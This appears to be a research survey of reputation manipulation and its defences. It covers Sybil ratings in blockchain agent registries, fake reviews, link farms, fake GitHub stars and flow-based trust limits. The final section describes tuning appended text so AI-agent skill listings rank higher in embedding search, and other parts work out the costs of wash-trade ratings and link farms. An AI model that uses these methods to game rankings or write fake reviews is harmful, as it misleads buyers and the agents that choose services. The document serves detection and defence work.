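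The flagged wallets' behavior makes an innocent explanation harder to believe. On BSC, one funder financed 20 wallets that wrote 21,863 of the chain's 29,444 records, and almost three quarters of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. The funding rule skips wallets funded by a contract, so the researchers found this group only by tracing the contract back to its operator.

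*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar concentration without using funding links. The first 10,000 agents on Ethereum had 980 feedback records from 197 addresses, and 645 of those records came from one address.

The motive is less clear. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings look like promotion. Among working agents that offered a service and had ratings from both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged ratings added a median of 15.9 points. But on BSC, flagged ratings lowered the median score by 9.1 points, and on Base they barely changed it. Reviewers on Base also rated 11,800 agents that had no description file, which nobody could have hired. Much of this was probably done by scripts going through the registry, for reasons that can't be determined from the data. The flagged ratings are useless as independent opinions either way, but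 they may not all have been attempts to cheat customers.

### Catching fake reviews by their words

Review sites have dealt with fake reviews for almost two decades, and researchers first tried to detect them from their text. Jindal and Liu (2008), in *Opinion Spam and Analysis*, collected 5.8 million Amazon reviews by 2.14 million people. They had no list of known fakes and could not reliably identify fakes by reading, because a competent fake looks like a real review. So they used near-duplicate reviews as a stand-in for known fakes, reasoning that someone who posts almost the same review under several names or for several products is probably not describing an experience.

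They then trained a classifier to identify the duplicates using other features. It reached an AUC of 78%, meaning it ranked a random duplicate above a random ordinary review 78% of the time. With the text alone, the AUC was only 63%. Most of the classifier's predictive power came from the reviewer's history and the product. A fake that nobody had copied would count as an ordinary review, so the figures may not apply to more careful spammers.

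Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, avoided having to identify fake reviews by commissioning them. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a dollar per review to write 400 fake positive reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, and matched these with 400 five-star reviews from TripAdvisor. Three human judges correctly classified between 53% and 62% of a sample. A classifier using word pairs and psychological categories of words was almost 90% accurate.

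Detecting fake reviews from their text is harder than that result suggested. People wrote all the fakes for the same job, imagining the same few hotels, which they had never seen. A classifier can learn that group's habits. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports on detecting lies in text, about 42% of which used fake-review tasks. Pooled accuracy in their meta-analysis was 74.4% where half the texts were deceptive. Adjusted for other differences between studies, accuracy was 81.1% when researchers tested on parts of the same dataset and 76.4% when they tested on a different one. Large language models did slightly worse than old statistical methods (78.7% against 79.9%).

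A detector with 74.4% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the reviews it flags. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites a UK government study that estimated that at least one in ten reviews on third-party shopping platforms are fake. Suppose a site has 1,000 reviews, 100 of them fake, and the detector is right 74.4% of the time on both fake and honest reviews. It would catch 74 fakes and flag 230 honest reviews, so about three out of four flagged reviews would be honest.

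### From single reviews to groups and networks

*Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews* (Mukherjee, Liu and Glance, 2012) describes a program that searched Amazon data for groups of people who had all reviewed the same three or more products. The program scored each group on factors such as how close together the reviews appeared, how far the ratings departed from everyone else's, how similar the wording was, and how soon after a product's launch the group reviewed it. Eight judges labelled about 2,400 groups, and the researchers were surprised to find that judging a group was much easier than judging a single review. A group's shared history provides evidence that a single review lacks, since five strangers are unlikely to praise the same three obscure products in the same week by chance.

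In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) studied what kinds of restaurants cheat, using 316,415 Yelp reviews of 3,625 restaurants in the Boston area. They treated the reviews that Yelp's filter had hidden, about 16%, as a stand-in for fakes. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones had more hidden five-star reviews, while chains, which depend less on Yelp, had fewer. Restaurants with more competition from similar places nearby received more hidden bad reviews. The method misses any fraud that Yelp's software doesn't recognise, and Yelp keeps the software's rules secret.

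*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) used private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers to identify about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. Ratings and sales rose while the sellers were buying reviews. After they stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that many customers had bought something worse than the ratings had led them to expect. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but typically after about 100 days, when the sellers had already benefited from them.

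A follow-up with Overgoor and Tosyali, *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure* (2022), used those products as training data. Products with bought reviews sit close together in the network of products and reviewers, because their sellers hire from the same pool of people. The app promoters whom Hernandez and colleagues studied were one such pool. A seller can easily reword a fake review, but to change his product's place in the network he has to find reviewers who don't work for anyone else. The clusters were tight enough that an algorithm could find many of the buyers without any labelled examples.

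### FRAUDAR and camouflage

A paid reviewer can try to blend in by also posting unpaid reviews of popular products. This camouflage defeats detectors that measure what share of an account's activity looks suspicious. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016) designed *FRAUDAR* to withstand it.

The method draws reviewers on one side, listings on the other, and a line for each review. For any set $S$ of reviewers and listings it computes a density score,

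$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\frac{1}{\log(d_j + 5)},$$

where the sum runs over the reviews that connect reviewers and listings within $S$, and $d_j$ is the total number of reviews that listing $j$ has from anyone. A review of a popular listing therefore counts for less, since many honest people review the same popular things. The algorithm starts with everyone, repeatedly removes whichever reviewer or listing contributes least, and keeps the set that had the highest score along the way. Hooi and colleagues proved that this set scores at least half as high as the best possible one. A site can also add points for accounts it already distrusts.

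Suppose, in an example loosely modelled on the 80 wallets on Base, that 80 wallets all rate the same ten listings, which have no other ratings. Each listing has $d_j = 80$, so with natural logarithms each rating is worth $1/\ln 85 = 0.225$. The 800 ratings add up to 180, and dividing by the combined number of wallets and listings, 90, gives a score of 2.0. If 80 honest agents all rate the same ten popular tools, and each tool has 10,000 ratings in total, their ratings are worth 0.109 each and the score is 0.97. Without the discount, both groups would score 8.9.

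Rating popular tools as camouflage takes fake wallets extra effort and gains them almost nothing. If each wallet adds ten ratings spread across hundreds of popular tools, the set's score stays at 2.0. The extra lines lead out of the set, so they don't enter the sum, and they don't change $d_j$ for the ten boosted listings. If the wallets all pick the same ten popular tools, they share even more targets and the highest score goes up.

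However, the operator gains a lot by splitting the ratings among more wallets. With 800 wallets and one rating each, the boosted listings have just as many ratings as before, but the score drops to 0.22, well below that of the honest agents. This is expensive on a shopping site, where each account needs a history to look credible. A wallet on Base costs next to nothing, so the real operator could easily have done it. Like lockstep detection, the method would also flag an honest company fleet.

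FRAUDAR worked well on Twitter accounts, which take some effort to build up. In a graph of 1.47 billion follower links, it found a dense group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had tweets showing that they used services selling followers.

### When models write the reviews

Fake reviews were already hard to detect from their text when people wrote them. To test fakes written by a model, Meng and colleagues took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, had OpenAI's o1 write 25 fake ones in a similar style, and showed all 50 reviews to 288 British adults. The participants were right 50.8% of the time. They recognised 65.8% of the real reviews and 35.8% of the fakes.

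Seven leading models from early 2025 did no better, with accuracies between 35.6% and 50%. One, Grok-3, classified every review as real. These models are nearly two years old, and 50 reviews from a single generator are a small test, so the result doesn't show what a current model could do, though the models that write reviews have improved too.

People spotted fake positive reviews more easily than fake complaints, apparently because they distrust praise that sounds too good. That makes the findings of *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) more worrying. The paper examines 2.8 million reviews on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses, from the weeks around ten dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI cut prices or released a model. It compares verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience, with unverified reviews of the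 same company.

After these dates, unverified reviews became slightly more negative relative to verified ones. The average rating fell by 0.017 stars, and the share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points. The change came from new models rather than price cuts. The researchers think firms were using AI to attack competitors, which fits Luca and Zervas's finding about nearby rivals. But the cause could also be that Trustpilot's filters catch fake praise more often than fake complaints, as the researchers acknowledge, or that better models help real but inarticulate customers complain. The effect is tiny, though it measures only the short-term response and leaves out fakes that Trustpilot had already removed. The reviews' length and similarity didn't change significantly, so there was little in the text for a detector to find.

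Purpose-built detectors may do better than general models at identifying machine-written reviews. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) reports good results on reviews by Gemini 2.0 Pro, a model that the detector had not seen in training. On an agent marketplace, however, such a detector would flag honest reviews as well as fake ones, because agents that have used a skill and review it honestly also produce machine-written text.

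Combining review text with other evidence still works. In *TH-GNN*, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) simulated language-model agents that post fluent reviews and plausible ratings to manipulate a recommender system. A detector that also used the network of accounts and the timing of their reviews beat the best text-only detector by 10.9 points on the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged reviews that are fake) with sensitivity (the share of fake reviews that are flagged).

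The most practical evidence comes from the Chinese retailer JD.com. For each suspicious review, the system that Lu, Li and colleagues describe in *JARVIS* (2026) finds the 25 most similar recent ones. It then adds the accounts, devices, network addresses and products connected to them, along with other reviews from the same sources, and a language model judges all of this together. Lu and colleagues compared the system with other detectors on 300,000 JD.com reviews. One of these, from Li, Qin and colleagues' *Spam Review Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), was built for Alibaba's second-hand app Xianyu and combines a network of users and items with the text of comments. Another, from Gambetti and Han's *Combat AI with AI* (2023), targets machine-written restaurant reviews.

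| Detector | Main evidence | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambetti and Han | Text | 0.916 | 0.648 |
| Li and colleagues | Text and network | 0.917 | 0.692 |
| He and colleagues | Network | 0.803 | 0.815 |
| JD.com's earlier system | Text and network | 0.953 | 0.830 |
| JARVIS | Text, network, accounts and devices | 0.988 | 0.901 |

The comparison isn't quite fair to He and colleagues, whose method was meant to find products that buy reviews rather than individual fakes. JARVIS's performance fell more when Lu and colleagues removed accounts, devices and other such links than when they removed similar reviews. Text still mattered, because dropping the comparison of meanings lowered both precision and sensitivity. It helped by connecting one review with others like it, which is close to what Jindal and Liu did with duplicates in 2008.

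In live use, JARVIS caught 27% more fake reviews than the earlier system and cut the time staff spent on each manual check by 75%. An agent marketplace would struggle to copy it because nearly all the ClawHub listings that Xiong and Zhang counted had no comments to compare, and an on-chain registry has wallet addresses rather than the phone data available to JD.com.

### Verified purchases and proof of payment

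A simpler defence is to accept reviews only from people who bought the product. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems without trustworthy purchase checks are now vulnerable to automated fraud. But sellers in the Facebook groups had already got round such checks by recruiting reviewers who bought the product on Amazon in the normal way, posted five stars, and got their money back from the seller through PayPal. Amazon could confirm the purchase even though the seller had paid for the review. Each fake review still cost the seller the product, shipping and Amazon's commission.

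The rule also shuts out some honest customers. On Trustpilot, unverified reviews averaged about one star less than verified reviews of the same company. Fake complaints may explain part of that gap, but Lerman and colleagues point out that businesses can encourage satisfied customers to leave verified reviews and that unhappy customers may prefer to stay anonymous. A site that counted only verified reviews would give businesses more control over their own scores.

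For agents, the equivalent is feedback that comes with proof of payment. ERC-8004 has an optional field for it, and clients on Base filled it in for 770 records. The funding method flagged 92.6% of these as Sybil, the same share as for records without any proof. This isn't surprising, because nobody checks the field and a client can type anything into it.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that a registry check that the payment exists, that it went to the agent's own wallet, and that it came before the rating. But they had difficulty matching payments with agents. Of 669 Base records that gave a payment identifier, 668 led to one escrow contract that many agents share, so the payment alone didn't show which agent had earned it. Only 6.2% of Base reviewers had ever made an x402 payment, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. If the registry enforced the rule, it would lose about 95% of its ratings,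 though this might do no harm given who wrote them.

Even a payment that passes every check may be a wash trade, which costs only the network fee. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) puts the average fee at about 1.7 cents across the chains studied.

Suppose each client of the earlier agent with ten ratings averaging 60 had paid it one dollar, and the registry weights ratings by money spent. To raise the average to 90, the owner needs a rating of 100 backed by a $30 payment. He can pay himself the $30 from a second wallet for about two cents in transaction fees. If the marketplace takes a 5% commission, as Agoragentic does, the same trick costs $1.50. The commission protects the rating more than the proof of payment does, and on a marketplace that charges no commission, requiring proof of payment adds only the transaction fee to the cost of faking a rating.

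Ramji and colleagues calculated what it would cost to reach the top of the recommendations for 813 real x402 buyers. One rule ranks sellers by how much they have received from other customers of the buyer's usual sellers. An attacker can beat it for two cents by making a tiny payment to one of those usual sellers and then a large one to himself. Ranking by the number of those customers instead of their spending raises the cost to $358. When sellers are ranked by payments from any buyer, first place costs $217,539, but only because the leader is so far ahead, and a place in the top 25 costs $310.

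Their alternative is to limit each customer's influence to the amount they have spent with sellers the buyer already uses, which an attacker can't get back. But a new buyer has no usual sellers, and a new seller has no rating until one of those customers pays it. Most buyers also don't stay long enough to build a history. Of the 136,646 that had paid someone in the 90 days before the cut-off, only 3,656 paid anyone in the next 30 days.

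## Manufactured links, stars and endorsements

Ramji and colleagues' rule for agent payments counts a customer's endorsement only if the buyer already has a reason to trust that customer. Search engines arrived at much the same idea after first treating every link on the web as an endorsement, which led spammers to manufacture links.

### PageRank and the link farm

PageRank, Google's original measure of a page's importance, treats a link from one page to another as a vote, and a vote counts for more if the page casting it has a high score itself. The score of page $i$ is

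$$p_i = c\sum_{j \to i}\frac{p_j}{\text{out}(j)} + \frac{1-c}{N},$$

where the sum runs over the pages $j$ that link to $i$, $\text{out}(j)$ is the number of links on page $j$, and $N$ is the number of pages on the web. The damping factor $c$ is usually 0.85. The formula describes a surfer who follows a random link 85% of the time and jumps to a random page the other 15%, and a page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there. Because of the random jumps, every page gets a score of at least $0.15/N$ just for existing.

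A link farm, which is a set of pages built to link to a target page and raise its rank, collects that minimum score from many pages at once. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best farm a spammer can build from $k$ pages of his own. Each of these boosting pages links only to the target, and the target links back to them. Any links the spammer has obtained from other people's sites also point to the target. If $\lambda$ is the rank arriving through those outside links, the target's score $p_0$ satisfies

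$$p_0 = c\lambda + c\left(c\,p_0 + \frac{k(1-c)}{N}\right) + \frac{1-c}{N}.$$

The bracket is the combined score of the boosting pages, which consists of what the target passes to them plus their minimum scores. Solving for $p_0$ gives

$$p_0 = \frac{1}{1-c^2}\left[c\lambda + \frac{(1-c)(ck+1)}{N}\right].$$

With $c = 0.85$, the factor in front is 3.6. It comes from the target's links back to the boosting pages, which let its rank circulate repeatedly, losing 15% at each step. Outside rank also loses 15% on its way in, so it is multiplied by 3.06 overall. Each boosting page adds about $0.46/N$.

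The table applies these formulas to a few cases, in units of $1/N$. On that scale, the average page scores at most 1.

| Structure | Target's score |
|---|---|
| No links at all | 0.15 |
| 1,000 boosting pages, no links back | 128 |
| 1,000 boosting pages, with links back | 460 |
| Two such farms whose targets link only to each other | 851 each |
| One boosting page and outside links worth 100 | 307 |

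The fourth row shows why spammers had an incentive to cooperate. The two farms have the same total rank as before, but none of it is wasted by going back to the boosting pages. The last row matters more for what happened later, because it shows that an outside link worth 100 has the same effect as about 667 boosting pages. Such a link could come from a page with a score of 1,000 and ten links on it.

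Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina assumed that a spammer has little control over links from outside pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques* objected that good link spammers had already stopped linking their own pages together and were getting links from as many pages as possible. This was one search marketer's reaction to a sentence in the paper's introduction, but the objection fits the formula, because anyone who can buy outside links has little need for a link farm.

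### Outliers, trusted seeds and known spam

The first farms were easy to spot because software had built them. *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2004) examined the distribution of links, page content and rates of page change across the web, and found that pages with extreme values were very likely to be spam. A farm depends on recycled rank, so its score climbs steeply as the damping factor $c$ rises. The survey *Adversarial Web Search* describes a method that calculates PageRank with several damping factors and flags high-ranking pages whose scores climb this way as suspects.

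TrustRank changes which sites receive the minimum score, rather than targeting the link farms. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, gave it only to a small set of sites that a person had checked, and let it spread from there through links in the usual way. They assumed that good pages seldom link to bad ones, which they called "approximate isolation".

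For a link farm, every term containing $k$ in the equation above disappears, because the boosting pages no longer receive a minimum score. The target is left with $3.06\lambda$, where $\lambda$ now counts only trust that arrives from outside the farm. A spammer therefore gains nothing by adding more pages, but he can still gain by getting a link from a trusted site, and his farm still triples the trust that link brings.

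The experiment used 31 million sites indexed by the search engine AltaVista in August 2003. To find good starting points, the researchers ran PageRank with all the links reversed, which favours sites whose links lead to many others. Many of the top-ranked sites belonged to spammers who had copied an entire public web directory. After removing sites that no major directory listed, the researchers checked 1,250 by hand and kept 178, all run by an identifiable body such as a university, government or company.

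"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" compared TrustRank with PageRank on a sample of 748 sites, 135 of them spam. It ranked every site in the crawl by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups, each holding 5% of the total score, so the top group had only 86 sites. It then cut the TrustRank list into groups of the same sizes.

| | PageRank | TrustRank |
|---|---|---|
| Spam in the top five groups | Almost 20% in the second group | Virtually none |
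| Where spam was most common | Groups 9 and 10, at 50% | The lower groups |

TrustRank moved spam sites in PageRank's second group down seven groups on average. It helped much less lower in the ranking. In its top ten groups, 86% of sites were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and those groups contained only 55% of the good sites. One of the researchers judged all the sites himself after watching AltaVista's spam specialists at work, so some bias is possible.

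Over 13 million sites had no incoming links, and TrustRank gave all of them a score of zero. This matters little for a search engine, since such sites rarely rank high anyway. It would matter more for a skill registry, because most of its listings have no endorsements. TrustRank also favours large communities on popular topics, and *Topical TrustRank* tries to correct this by running the calculation separately for each topic, using that topic's own trusted sites.

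Distrust can also spread through links, but in the other direction. A page's owner chooses what it links to but can't stop spammers from linking to it, so a page that links to known spam is itself suspect. A method known as BadRank or anti-TrustRank starts from confirmed spam and follows links backwards, and *Adversarial Web Search* reports that it worked well in experiments. The survey also covers milder measures. In doubtful cases, a search engine can ignore suspicious links without penalizing the page. It can also treat all the pages on one domain as a single voter, because a domain costs money and a page doesn't. This is similar to counting 200 agents in one company as one user.

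### Penguin and the trade in links

Approximate isolation, the assumption that good sites rarely link to bad ones, fails wherever strangers can write on a good site. Spammers posted links in comments and on message boards, and some built what Gyöngyi and colleagues call a honey pot, a useful resource that attracts honest links but contains hidden links to spam. In 2005 the search engines agreed on a tag called nofollow, which a site can add to a link to show that it isn't vouching for the destination. The tag deals with comment spam, but someone selling a link has a strong incentive to leave it off.

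Google's Penguin update, released in April 2012, targeted sites that had bought links or built them with software. Google said it would noticeably affect about 3.1% of searches in English. Penguin lowered the rank of the whole site, and a site that cleaned up its links had to wait for Google to run the filter again, which could take more than a year. In September 2016 Google made Penguin run continuously and switched from demoting sites to discounting the bad links. This also eased a worry that businesses could lower their rivals' rankings by buying bad links for them. Since 2019 Google has treated the nofollow link attribute as a hint it may overrule. In December 2022 it began using its machine-learning system, SpamBrain, to find both the sites that buy links and the sites that exist to sell them.

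Link sellers responded by exploiting sites that were already trusted. Some bought expired domains, which still had the honest links their former owners had earned. Others paid respected sites to host pages that had little to do with the rest of the site. TrustRank's arithmetic would lead us to expect both practices, since a spammer's own pages had lost their value but links from trusted sites had not. Google banned both in March 2024.

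None of these announcements included an error rate, so nobody outside Google can say how many bought links still work. The best public measurements of manufactured endorsements come from GitHub, where the records are open.

### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub, the site where most open-source software is developed, lets users "star" a repository, the folder that holds a project's code. Many skills and MCP servers are kept in GitHub repositories, so a catalogue that lists them can copy the star count, including any fake stars, along with the description. Sellers offer stars in batches of 50 or 100. Some users trade stars with each other, and at least one company has given gifts to people who starred its project.

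*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes StarScout, a detector run on the 326 million stars in GitHub's public event log from July 2019 to December 2024. StarScout looks for two patterns. The first is an account that stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and never appears again. The second is lockstep behaviour, which StarScout finds with CopyCatch, the Facebook method described earlier. The settings require at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, with each repository getting at least 25 stars from the group within 30 days. A seller who retired each account after two or three jobs might evade both tests.

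StarScout found 6.0 million suspected fake stars on 26,254 repositories, but some of those repositories were innocent, because fake accounts also star popular projects, probably as camouflage. The researchers therefore kept only repositories that had received more than 50 fake stars in a single month, where fake stars made up more than half of that month's total and more than a tenth of the repository's all-time total. That left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

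To measure how much StarScout misses, the researchers tested it on a malware campaign that other investigators had already documented. StarScout found 688 of the 847 repositories involved (81%) and 76% of the accounts. False alarms are harder to count because nobody can confirm that a given star is fake, so as a substitute the researchers checked whether flagged repositories were still on GitHub in January 2025. By then, 90% were gone, compared with 5% of ordinary repositories with at least 50 stars. Among accounts, 57% of those flagged were gone, compared with 3.5% of ordinary ones.

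This is good evidence that StarScout finds problematic repositories. It is weaker evidence that their stars are fake, since GitHub may have removed many of these repositories for malware or piracy without looking at their stars. It also doesn't show how well StarScout detects a legitimate startup that bought a few hundred stars from a careful seller. The researchers say the results aren't enough to punish anyone. Even if 99% of the list were correct, about 180 repositories would be on it by mistake.

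The link with malware is strong, though partly inferred, because nobody can now check what was in most of the flagged repositories. The deleted ones had names that advertised cracked Adobe software, cryptocurrency trading bots and game cheats, and 84% of all the flagged repositories were active for less than ten days. In a random sample of 299 of the 1,783 surviving repositories, taken after excluding those that had trended or were linked to published packages, 31% were spam or phishing. One repository that the researchers reported was presented as a blockchain application, but its code stole cryptocurrency. At least 109 of its 111 stars were probably fake.

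AI projects were the largest category among the surviving repositories that weren't spam. Many belonged to academic papers or to startups building on language models. Investors often treat stars as a sign of traction.

Fake stars never made up more than 1% of all GitHub stars in any month. But they were concentrated on a few targets, and in July 2024 one in six repositories that received 50 or more stars had a fake star campaign. Most repositories with these campaigns never reached GitHub's Trending page. An archive that covers five programming languages lists only 78 that did, which suggests that a ranking can resist fake stars even when the raw star count can't.

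The researchers also tested whether fake stars attract real ones. A repository that gained 1% more fake stars in a month gained about 0.07% more real stars in the next month and 0.03% more in the month after. The association was about five times larger for real stars. After two months, the association with fake stars turned negative. These are correlations, and builders who buy stars may also be more likely to neglect their projects. The results also describe people browsing GitHub. In a marketplace that sorts by stars, bought stars would raise a listing directly, even if they impressed no one.

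The security company Socket has since added StarScout's results to its product, which warns customers whose software depends on a project with a history of fake stars. The product raised alerts for 283 of two million customer software inventories. The number is small because few of the flagged repositories are published as packages that other software can install.

The researchers recommend giving more weight to stars from established accounts or from developers who use the project. They also found malicious repositories that had lost all their stars but were still online, which suggests that GitHub was deleting fake accounts without checking what those accounts had promoted.

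### Why copying the whole network works

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that, without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources. A marketplace that lets anyone open an account therefore has to assume that some of its users are Sybils, or false identities controlled by one party. It can limit what they achieve by giving some accounts more weight than others.

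Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that symmetric reputation functions can't stop people from using fake identities to raise their rank. A reputation function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links between participants and not on who they are. PageRank is symmetric, and so is a plain count of stars. Suppose an attacker copies the entire network, making a fake twin of every listing and reviewer and repeating every link among the twins. The twin of the top listing has the same position in its half of the network as the original has in the other half, so a symmetric function must give both the same score.

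The solution is to measure reputation from a specific starting point, such as a set of trusted accounts or the buyer who is asking. Copying the network then fails, because no link connects the copy to the starting point. TrustRank is asymmetric in this sense, but it still isn't Sybil-proof, because a link farm can triple the trust it receives from outside.

Cheng and Friedman showed that reputation based on flow can close this gap under certain conditions. Each link is like a pipe with a limited capacity, and a listing's reputation is the most that can flow from the viewer to the listing at once. That flow can't exceed the total capacity of any set of pipes whose removal would cut off the viewer from the listing. If honest participants have two links to a group of fakes, each with a capacity of 10, no more than 20 can reach the group, even if the fakes give the links among themselves a capacity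 of 1,000 or recruit 10,000 more fakes.

SybilRank, which Qiang Cao and colleagues published in 2012, applies a looser version of this idea to social networks. It starts from users known to be real and passes trust along friendships for a small number of steps, so that trust spreads fairly evenly among real users but little of it crosses the few friendships that connect them to fakes. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts. The Spanish social network Tuenti tried SybilRank and found that about 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts it inspected after user reports.

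### AgentValve: limits on trust between agents

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, apply the flow idea to agents that choose and pay for services without a person checking. Each link in their network is an amount of money that one agent trusts another with. If agent E wants to pay C five dollars and has never dealt with it, the payment goes through only if there is a chain of trust from E to C, for example through B, with at least five dollars of unused capacity on every link. The money goes straight from E to C. The capacity along the chain is set aside until E gives feedback:

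- After positive feedback, the capacity becomes available again, and E gains a direct link to C worth five dollars.
- After neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, the capacity becomes available again and nothing else changes.
- After negative feedback, the capacity is gone for good.

At any moment, the honest agents together can't lose more than the total capacity of the links they have extended to dishonest ones. The researchers tested this by adding up to 10,000 fake identities behind a fixed set of links. Two simpler rules, which set spending limits based on the number or total value of positive reviews, authorised payments in proportion to the number of fakes, while AgentValve's limit stayed the same. This confirms that the software does what the proof requires, but the experiment held constant the number of links from honest agents to fakes, which an attacker would try to raise.

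A new seller has no links, so AgentValve lets it buy one from a trusted founding participant for a fee equal to the capacity it receives. A hundred fake sellers therefore pay a hundred times as much as one. Dishonest buyers can also pay honest sellers and then leave negative feedback, which destroys capacity between honest agents. Limiting the length of the chains of links caps this damage. With chains of up to 16 links, each dollar paid to honest agents can destroy at most 15 dollars of their capacity, and a constructed case reached that maximum.

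How useful this would be today depends on how well connected real agents are. The researchers built a network from payments among owners of agents registered on Ethereum between January and August 2026, optimistically treating every payment as a satisfied purchase. The network had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links, with a median capacity of about $12. Only 1.8% of possible buyer-seller pairs had any chain between them. The researchers then drew 100 test payments from the connected pairs. The network had too little capacity for 44 of them, and 50 went through at the most generous settings. A payment between two owners picked at random would have around a 1% chance of success, although real buyers don't pick sellers at random and new ones can get started through a founding participant. On dense artificial networks, nearly every payment succeeded.

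The thin network is also fragile. Removing its most important link cut off 12% of the connected pairs, and removing five cut off 30%. The cheapest payment costs 4 to 21 cents in Ethereum fees, several times the one-cent price of many services that agents buy. A cheaper blockchain would reduce these fees.

### Do honest parties avoid fake ones?

All these defences work best if honest participants rarely connect to fake ones. On the web of 2003 they mostly didn't, judging by TrustRank's clean top groups. But *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011), by Zhi Yang and colleagues, examined more than 600,000 fake accounts on the Chinese social network Renren and found that they had made friends with ordinary users instead of forming tight clusters of their own. Such a network would have many links between real and fake accounts, whereas SybilRank assumes there are few.

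Agents probably connect to strangers even more readily than people do. Silverfort's test agent chose a skill because it had the highest score, and an agent built to finish tasks may leave positive feedback for anything that returns a plausible answer. In AgentValve, each purchase that gets positive feedback automatically creates a new link. A seller who does 200 honest jobs at five dollars each, and gets positive feedback for all of them, has 1,000 dollars of trust and can then cheat for up to that amount. He has to do the work first, but for an automated service it might cost him very little.

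The limit on losses holds even if honest agents trust carelessly, though it becomes larger. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it applies at any one moment, not to the total over time. If a buyer doesn't notice before the deadline that a service was worthless, the system treats the silence as neutral feedback and restores the capacity, so the seller can cheat again. With 20 dollars of trust and a one-day deadline, the seller could take 20 dollars a day until somebody complained. A longer deadline would give buyers more time to notice, but it would also lock up capacity for longer, and a malicious buyer could exploit that by making payments and never giving feedback.

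## Listing text written to win searches and agent choices

Faking downloads, reviews and stars takes accounts, wallets or accomplices, which a marketplace can try to trace. Builders can manipulate a listing's text without any of these, because they write it themselves and can keep changing it until a version works.

### Keyword stuffing

Early search engines ranked web pages largely by how often the searcher's words appeared on them. Spammers therefore repeated popular search terms, often in the background colour so that visitors wouldn't notice. This practice is called keyword stuffing.

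Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, who worked on the study of outliers in the last section, joined Alexandros Ntoulas to write *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006). They judged 17,168 pages by hand, found that 2,364 were spam, and looked for measurable differences between the spam and the other pages. A page that repeats the same phrases shrinks a lot when compressed, and 70% of the pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less were spam. They also measured title length, how probable each page's word sequences were, and the share of very common words, since a list of keywords leaves out the small words that ordinary sentences need.

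No single feature was good enough, but a classifier that combined them caught 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages (86%) and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 good ones (1.3%).

App stores had the same problem with titles and mostly dealt with it by limiting their length. Apple capped app names at 50 characters in 2016 and later at 30. Google limited titles to 30 characters in 2021 and banned claims such as "number one" from them. Wei Zhang's video skill lost its ClawHub rankings when he cut its name to 30 characters.

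A limit on title length would still work on a skill registry. Ntoulas and colleagues' spam-detection features are less promising, because builders no longer have to repeat text to raise their scores.

### Text aimed at the search score

Listing text now matters both when the registry's search function scores it against a query and when an agent chooses among the best matches.

To test the search stage, Saha and colleagues took 100 ClawHub skills, the top 20 in each of five categories, and added about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) to each skill's main file. That is roughly 1% of an average file, too little to change how well the file compresses. A small language model proposed additions, and a program kept the ones that moved the file's embedding closer to that of a query such as "travel". The added text was a string of loosely related words at the end of an otherwise normal file.

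With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small as the search model, the altered file scored higher than the original in 86% of cases, by an average of 16%. Because a skill has to outrank competing skills, Saha and colleagues also ranked each altered skill against the top 20 in its category. The first row of the table gives the approximate result for a skill placed at random.

| How the added text was made | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
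|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| Using scores from the OpenAI model itself | 56% | 65% | 80% |
| Using scores from a different embedding model | 14–18% | 24–27% | 50% |
| Using the internals of a different embedding model | 23–24% | 24–28% | 60–62% |

The attack works well for someone who can query the registry's own embedding model. Text tuned with another model's scores still beat the original in about 80% of pairs, but it ranked no better than chance. A registry that uses a commercially available model makes the attack easy, since anyone can tune text on the same model for a small fee.

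Weighting by popularity weakens the attack. Saha and colleagues next used the ClawHub-style score, which also counts word matches and downloads. When they gave the altered skill an average number of downloads, it beat the baseline in 74% of cases. They also altered copies of the 50 newest skills on ClawHub and assumed the attacker had no download history. The altered versions won 94% of the time at launch and 40% an hour later.

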